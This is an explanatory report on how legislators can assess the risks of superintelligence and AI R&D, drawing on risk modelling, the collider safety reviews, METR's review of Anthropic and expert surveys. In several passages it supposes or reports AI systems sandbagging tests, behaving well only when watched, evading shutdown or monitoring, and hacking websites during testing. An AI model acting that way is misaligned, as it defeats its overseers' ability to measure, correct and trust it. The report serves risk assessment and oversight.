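| Chance of spreading undetected | 40% | 50% |
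| Chance that the victim pays | 25% | 25% |
| Loss per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $60 million | $150 million |

In this example, AI adds $90 million a year, and slightly more of the increase comes from each attack being more likely to succeed than from there being more attacks. The simulation replaces each figure in the table with a range. If the expected loss is above $500 million in 800 of 10,000 runs, the model's estimate of the probability that it is that high is 8 per cent.

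This table is more useful to a legislator than a benchmark score because it suggests where defences would help most and makes predictions that could turn out false. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't rise, someone should review the model. Regulators can also compare such estimates with a limit, as they do in aviation, where US guidance allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

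The method loses much of its support when the scenario is loss of control to a superintelligence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no risk "without AI" to estimate from history in such cases, though they believe the method can be extended to cover them. The experts would have to estimate how likely a system that can solve a given task is to evade shutdown, with no past cases to reason from. The curve relating benchmark results to probability would therefore show only their intuitions.

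The models also assign zero probability to any route to harm missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues adopt this as a simplification, and it may not matter much for ransomware over the next 12 months, because criminals mostly repeat what has worked. It is a much worse assumption for a system that can plan better than the people who drew the diagram.

### Problems the modellers have not solved

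*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what the field still lacks. Two of its co-authors, Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, helped devise the six-step method, so the list does not come only from critics of the approach.

Nobody can model every scenario, so many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound is useful for comparing defences or finding the most dangerous route, but it cannot show that a system is safe, because the missing scenarios could account for most of the risk. An assessor who reports a risk of "at least 1 per cent" should expect some readers to remember the figure without the qualifier.

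Most current models also treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably good at hiding it too. Assuming independence can greatly change the answer. If four safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing against some future system, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. If they would all fail together, because a single ability such as deceiving human reviewers defeats them all, the chance is one in ten. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for the probability of each stage given success at the earlier ones, but they leave out other connections, such as easier attacks attracting more attackers. Modelling every connection soon becomes impractical, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

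The inputs are weak as well. Benchmarks are better at showing whether an ability exists than how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen next. They stop being informative when leading models get nearly everything right, and models may recognise that they are being tested. Incident reports seldom record what part AI played, and as attackers adopt AI, it will get harder to tell how they would have done without it. Murray and colleagues add that a model could underperform in tests, deliberately or because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Every estimate that relied on those tests would then be too low, and averaging the estimates would not correct the error.

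Most models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other. Modellers can add those responses, but each one needs more parameters, and the workshop's participants doubted that the data justified more detail. A diagram with 50 boxes may look more scientific than one with five while depending on ten times as many guesses.

The hardest problem is checking whether a model is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in question here have not happened, and the purpose of the models is to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest some partial checks:

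- Modellers can vary each input and see whether the conclusion survives.
- They can compare single links with experiments, such as trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with and without AI.
- They can record the assumption behind each number, and revise the model when new evidence undermines it.

The experiments are the most valuable of these checks because they can prove a number wrong. A model that passes the other two is stable and well documented but could still be mistaken.

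Workshop participants leaned towards using several models built on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Models that give different estimates of annual damage may still point to the same defence as the best of three, and that can be enough for a decision. But such agreement is reassuring only if the results could have differed. If five teams all assume that an AI cannot recognise a test, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Participants also wanted one organisation to build a model and another to audit it, since a firm paid to advise a developer has reasons not to find fault later.

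### Discounting an argument that may be wrong

Every estimate of this kind is conditional on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a report giving a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster has really given the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. To get the chance of disaster itself, a reader has to allow for a mistake:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

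The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a developer argues that the chance of losing control of a new system is one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it is. The calculation is then:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving the chance of a mistake would halve the risk, while cutting the developer's figure to one in a billion would hardly change it. An assessor therefore has a practical reason to spend money on checking a safety argument before asking for a more precise one.

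An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues give an example of each. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. If each of the three parts has a 99 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier parts are right, the whole argument has a 97 per cent chance.

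Ord and colleagues consider how often expert arguments fail, starting with retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a minimum for the share that are flawed. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. A 1 per cent chance of error therefore seems too low for an argument about superintelligence, where there is no settled theory to start from.

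The correction raises the risk here only because the developer's figure was so low. It makes little difference to moderate estimates and lowers very high ones, so it should be applied to pessimists' arguments as well as developers' assurances. If an argument concludes that superintelligence would be 99 per cent certain to destroy humanity, someone who gives that argument a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and sees a 10 per cent risk otherwise, should put the danger at about 72 per cent.

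### The particle-collider reviews

Physicists had to make safety arguments of this kind for two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. One fear was that RHIC might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

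The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach, and the Moon has survived. An influential analysis developed this argument for RHIC and put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in its reasoning. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the published risk.

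The argument did have a gap. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to consider the question would still be living on a planet that had survived, and their records would look much like ours. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues on how long a flaw can go unnoticed, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is unsound.

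The main worry about the LHC was that it might create microscopic black holes, and the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in three steps. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. Third, if they were stable and neutral, either they would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

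Each layer covers for a failure of the one before. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, would all fail only once in a million cases. Layers would help an AI developer in the same way, but only if they were independent. Safety tests, monitoring and staged release could all fail together if a system behaved well only when it detected signs that people were watching.

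Giddings and Mangano published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should handle such cases, notes that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The physics may well imply such a figure if it is right, but nobody could be that sure that it is right, or even that they had copied the figure correctly.

### The objection that the inputs are guesses

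The formula requires the chance that an argument is unsound and the risk if it is, and both are guesses. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what the risk would be if the collider argument failed. The result depends so heavily on these guesses that anyone who wants a frightening number can get one by choosing high values. With the developer's one-in-a-million figure, a trusting reviewer who puts both unknowns at 0.1 per cent gets a total risk of two in a million. A suspicious reviewer who puts them at 10 per cent and 50 per cent gets 5 per cent, which is 25,000 times as much.

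A related complaint is that following the formula would rule out every action, since no one can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answers the pencil case but doesn't settle the matter for AI, where people dispute whether the mechanism is plausible and some think that going without advanced AI would be dangerous too.

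*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities more generally. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the 1986 launch without data from a large number of trials. It argues that imprecise and contested figures are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to them when doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for proper statistics, but it does not justify trusting any particular figure. Leaving the developer's estimate uncorrected is also a guess, because it assumes that the chance of a mistake is zero.

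The guesses do less damage if the assessor works backwards from the decision, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. They supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives in return for the collider's discoveries. With 6.5 billion people at stake, the chance that the safety argument was unsound, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it was, had to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 were unsound, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument.

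The same can be done for a vote on AI. In the earlier example, a pause was worth having if the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.5 per cent. If a legislator sees a 10 per cent chance that the developers' safety argument is unsound, the pause is worth having if the risk of catastrophe in that case is above about 5 per cent. If the legislator sees only a 1 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, the risk would have to be above about 50 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, but a committee can ask witnesses whether they would put the risk above or below 5 per cent if the argument were unsound, and why.

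## Using developers' information without adopting their framing

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model, called Model 2, that was stronger than any it had released. It does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing public models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on an internal test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had once had to solve, against 50.3 per cent for the released Mythos 5.

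Including unreleased models can also change the estimate of a trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old pace. Adding the internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible and raises the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

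An assessor therefore needs developers' help, and developers have some good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. But the people who supply the evidence can influence what counts as danger, which comparisons look natural and which questions nobody asks. This can happen without bad faith, because an assessor who spends months using a company's data and vocabulary may stop noticing alternatives.

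### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies meter and sell model use), which METR mostly used for data analysis. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

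Most of the team supported that estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

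A careful reader might accept from the benchmarks alone that progress has sped up, but would have little reason to conclude that its pace has doubled. METR bases its firmer conclusion partly on evidence that is not public.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it by October. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right, because someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

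Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter a lot to Congress because they affect how long it has to act. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot see the detailed analysis behind that conclusion.

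Anthropic said it withheld the confidential details because competitors could use them to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is respectable on safety grounds, because publishing the details could speed up the race that people are worried about. But a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would withhold the same facts, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from the redactions.

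METR kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Without that right, readers might have mistaken the benchmark analysis for the whole case, and either dismissed the conclusion as weak or trusted it for the wrong reasons. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

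Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026). Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thought METR's August report on a hacking incident came fairly close, because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as Cotra could, but the November assessment did not make that possible.

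Anthropic also influenced which questions METR answered. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. A legislator might well want that figure. Readers know about the planned check only because METR disclosed it.

### The August risk report, in public and in private

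Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July, the report's cut-off date, were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by automating AI research.

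In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

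The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A legislator could have read it and concluded that the threshold was still some way off. METR's correction came 16 weeks after the cut-off date. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

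In May, METR (2026) reviewed the previous edition, from February, and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but partly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It judged the evidence in the report itself inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and, in summarising it, had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. Readers therefore have to check what an external reviewer looked at, because this can differ considerably between reviews.

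Even a fully candid company can disclose only what it has noticed. Mowshowitz writes that in Anthropic's testing, AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### Has Anthropic met its own threshold?

On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement alongside a document from the day before that seems to contradict it.

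| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the doubling | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Not yet a factor of 2 | Brinsa |
| August | Private risk report | Probably just under 2, plausibly over | Brinsa |
| Late September | Documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| By early November | First amended prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | Zinner |
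| 5 November | METR's review | Plausible that the July models had crossed it | METR |
| 9 November | Documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" | Zinner |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | Met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Zinner |

Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the earlier one covers only Mythos 5.2, while the later one is based on Anthropic's expectations for its research as a whole. Still, someone quoting only one could tell Congress either that Anthropic had passed its warning line or that its newest model had not.

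The wording of the threshold also matters, because it counts only acceleration attributable to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guessed, then AI has raised the pace from 1 to 1.8, which is short of a doubling. If the pace has actually tripled, the same share raises it to 2.6, well past the threshold. Without the word "attributable", METR's central estimate would be exactly at the threshold. An assessor who adopts the threshold also adopts the company's baseline and its rule for deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

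Anthropic regards the doubling as an early warning. It is most concerned about an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year. According to Mowshowitz, the company plans to finish four things by the time it reaches the threshold: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. Slower development is not on this list. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic has changed the wording of its thresholds, and expects any leading developer to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. That prediction may be unfair, but nothing outside the company prevents it from making such a change.

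### Measures developed with the companies being measured

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, the government's main evaluator of the most capable systems. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies whose systems it will evaluate.

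The practical case for working with developers is that they have the models, the latest testing methods and the people who know how to use them, and the government lacks access to all of these. Khan accepts that working together would close this gap quickly, but calls it a choice, since the government could acquire what it needs and run the evaluations alone. Khan thinks a government-run system might be more independent than a new industry of private assessors and even faster to create, because it would have only about five leading developers to cover.

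The choice of measure could greatly affect the result. A developer might propose measuring loss of control by ordering a model to shut down in 1,000 staged tests, and the model might fail to shut down twice. An outsider might instead measure how often the same model evades monitoring in everyday work inside the company, where there are fewer signs that it is being tested, and might find a rate many times higher. Both measures are reasonable, but a developer will naturally propose the one it already uses, and a public body in a hurry will be tempted to accept it.

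Khan criticizes the blueprint most sharply for restricting "safety" to catastrophic dangers, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan calls this its most consequential framing choice and considers it defensible, since catastrophic dangers are the worst, but also convenient for companies that sell products. The blueprint does not define "severe risk", although that phrase determines which evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules apply. Developers would also decide what to redact from their own reports, and the annual audit would not check those decisions. Khan proposes that developers file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone be assigned to rule on disputed redactions.

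Developers do not all want the same rules, so an assessor can compare their proposals to see what each one takes for granted. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework eight days after OpenAI proposed its own. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company with a dangerous model would not be covered, and Anthropic concedes that the rules may eventually need a threshold based on capability. By Khan's account, Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. OpenAI's would not, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Someone who read only the OpenAI document might not notice that an evaluator could have the power to refuse a release.

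### Regulatory capture

People often describe arrangements like these as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns its regulator away from the public interest. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard of proof in "Preventing Regulatory Capture" (2013). A critic has to say what the public interest requires, then show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry acted to cause the shift. In the same book, James Kwak described a less deliberate version called cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, admire its status or belong to the same social circles.

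Kevin Wei and colleagues applied the idea to AI in "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024), interviewing 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a main channel of industry influence and 13 named advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, nine information management, and seven the industry's social status. The interviews are evidence of what informed people believe is happening, but they do not measure how far any policy moved, so they fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. They do suggest that an assessor should worry at least as much about who chose the questions as about lobbying.

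The strongest recent criticism of METR is mostly about its social ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that free tokens are worth money. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, Gyges argues, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. Gyges traces part of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

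METR has partial answers to some of this. It reports raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It also disclosed that a member of the November team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. Visiting staff under H.R. 10946 could raise the same difficulty inside Congress. METR also has access and tokens from several of Anthropic's competitors, which makes it less dependent on any one company but no less dependent on the industry.

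The point about access is harder to answer. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices but kept the authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds its equity or depends on it financially, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators.

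None of this shows that METR has softened a finding. A direct test would be to give the same internal data to a second team, chosen by Congress or a regulator, and compare the conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests the blunter method of having Congress subpoena the full report. Both would rely on legal powers, as the testing programme in S. 2938 does, and would make access depend less on developers' goodwill.

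### Warnings that also advertise

METR's main finding contradicted what Anthropic had told the public in August, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the finding was not obviously unwelcome to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan while playing down the danger. Someone thinking of buying the shares would find a doubling in the pace of progress attractive, even though it would alarm a safety researcher.

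Bass (2026) goes much further, alleging that METR and other groups that warn about AI depend on funders who hold Anthropic stock, and that alarm has become part of Anthropic's business model. The statement that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" conflicts with METR's account of taking no payment, and a shared funder does not prove that anyone changed a conclusion. The narrower claim that warnings about a product's power can help sell it is plausible and does not require a conspiracy.

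Others take the warnings as sincere. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports at first but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming things it did not have to. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues that Anthropic was right to warn about self-improving AI but understated the risks.

Asking how much a statement would hurt the company if people believed it is more useful to an assessor than trying to settle anyone's motives. Admitting that monitoring failed is embarrassing and could bring regulators in, so the admission deserves some trust even before anyone checks it. Announcing that a product is dangerously powerful might not hurt the company at all, so that claim needs more support from other sources.

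Campaigners and funders have their own framing too. The sponsors of the ban bill wrote its definition of superintelligence, just as Anthropic wrote its own threshold. A foundation worried mainly about extinction will tend to pay for studies of extinction, and a reader may then mistake the amount of research for the size of the risk. Mowshowitz, who expects rapid self-improvement to end badly and probably fatally for everyone, is not a neutral reader of company documents either. An assessor should treat all of them as informed parties with a stake in the answer.

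### Whether anyone examined stopping

Developers often assume further progress will happen and plan around it. In the preamble to its blueprint, OpenAI describes what societies will need "as RSI [recursive self-improvement] emerges", rather than if it emerges. Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve AI, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow frontier AI development.

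The assumption can also enter through a calculation. In its August report, Anthropic considered both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other companies' models exist. Suppose that five developers could each build a system that would create a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the total risk would stay at 5 per cent however many of them built it. Each could truthfully state that its own project has a marginal risk of zero, because the other four would go ahead anyway. Yet if all five stopped, the 5 per cent risk would disappear. Marginal risk may be the right figure for a company deciding alone, but it is the wrong one for Congress, which can bind every American developer at once. An assessor would still have to estimate what foreign developers would do.

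Developers do not always rule out stopping. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Anthropic's research arm wanted the world to keep open the option to slow or pause development. The company has also written that slowing down would probably be good "if it were possible". Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing one kind of training to improve safety. An assessor can therefore investigate who would have to stop, how anyone would verify it, and what people would lose in the meantime, rather than accept one side's claim that stopping is unrealistic without checking it.

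### Checks a reader can apply

A legislator's aide with an hour to spend on a report about superintelligence could usefully ask five things.

1. Who wrote the definitions? Find the source of each threshold, then substitute a different party's version and see whether the conclusion survives. If the report's authors have not done this, the aide often can.
2. Did anyone examine halting? Look for an estimate of what would happen if one developer stopped, and a separate one for all of them stopping. A report that compares only different ways of continuing has left out an option that some members of Congress have already put in a bill.
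3. What did the developer withhold? A good report lists the subjects of its redactions and states whether they affected the findings. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, the evaluators could state that, with exceptions noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". In November they could not. When reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) also considered how far the redactions went and whether it agreed with the stated reasons, which is more helpful than repeating the reasons.
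4. Who could veto the text? Control over conclusions is the most serious kind, and METR kept that for itself. But a developer that can approve evidence, cancel a question or withdraw access also has a partial veto, and a report may mention only the first of these.
5. Did the authors print dissent? The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had Claude review part of the August report and published its criticisms. Claude judged one section too reassuring, and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents. Its review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk level. Printing this was to Anthropic's credit, though a company's own model is an odd choice of independent critic. Dissent is most useful when readers learn what the dissenters would have concluded and why.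 Knowing that METR's team was "not unanimous" about the doubling does not tell a legislator whether the minority thought the true figure was higher or lower.

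## Eliciting judgements from experts

An assessor who had read every document inside Anthropic would still have to ask people what they expect to happen next. Legislators already do this at hearings, but each member asks different questions, and a fluent witness can easily be more persuasive than a well-informed one. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining probability judgements and recording the reasons for them. The assessor picks experts by a stated rule, asks them all the same questions, and trains them to express uncertainty in numbers. The experts give private estimates, discuss why they differ, and revise their estimates in private.

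An elicitation procedure can stop the answer from depending on who spoke first, although it cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack. It can also show outsiders how much the answer depends on who took part and how the assessor worded the questions, both of which matter a great deal for superintelligence.

### Who counts as an expert on superintelligence

Experts cannot estimate the risks of superintelligence from experience, as surgeons can with an operation they have performed hundreds of times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, points out that AI experts have no track record of predicting even artificial general intelligence. It is therefore hard to judge their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

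An assessor can still find people who know about parts of the question. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train models, security specialists know how intruders get past controls, and economists know how slowly firms adopt new tools. Many of the people who study the risk of losing control of AI took up the subject because it already worried them. Leaving them out would exclude most of the people who know the argument in detail, but a panel made up only of them would probably be more worried than experts in general.

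*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides unusually clear evidence of how much the choice of experts matters. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to four groups. Respondents were asked to assume that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

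| Group | Invited | Replied | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

The average for all respondents was 18 per cent, but people from the general-intelligence conferences had by far the highest response rate and made up over 40 per cent of the sample. If each group were weighted by the number of people invited, the average would be about 12 per cent. There is no correct ratio of philosophers to engineers for such a sample, so neither average is the correct one.

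*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts, and that researchers who work on general intelligence may be inclined to expect it early. The objection is reasonable, but enthusiasm for the technology can't fully explain the differences in the table. Many people at the philosophy conference doubted that AI would progress easily, yet they gave catastrophe three times the probability that the Greek researchers did.

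A much larger survey has a similar problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. It is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the organisation that ran it in late 2023. About 58 per cent of respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. But only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part. If 40 per cent of the others would have given such an answer, the true share for the whole field would be about 43 per cent. The true share could equally be higher than 58 per cent, since researchers who are worried about AI might be too busy working on it to fill in a survey.

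People who volunteer to make forecasts can differ even more from the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10 per cent, while 38 per cent of the AI Impacts respondents gave 10 per cent or more. Half of Epoch's group expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. The AI Impacts forecast for the same milestone was 2047, partly because its respondents answered earlier, when AI was less capable.

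An assessor can make selection effects visible but cannot remove them. The simplest way is to set the number of panel places for each field before inviting anyone, let people on both sides of the dispute nominate some members, and publish the results for each group as well as for the whole panel. A legislator learns more from "between 6 and 24 per cent, depending on which experts we asked" than from "18 per cent".

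### How the wording changes the answer

The AI Impacts survey shows how much the wording of a question can affect experts' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

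Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But a gap of more than 60 years had also appeared in the surveys of 2016 and 2022, so it was not a fluke. (In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away.) Grace and colleagues do not know the cause and suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expected a world war could consistently give a later date for occupations.
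- The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking through particular jobs may make automation seem harder.
- Some people may have answered the occupations question by estimating when employers would replace workers, despite an instruction to consider only whether machines could do the work.

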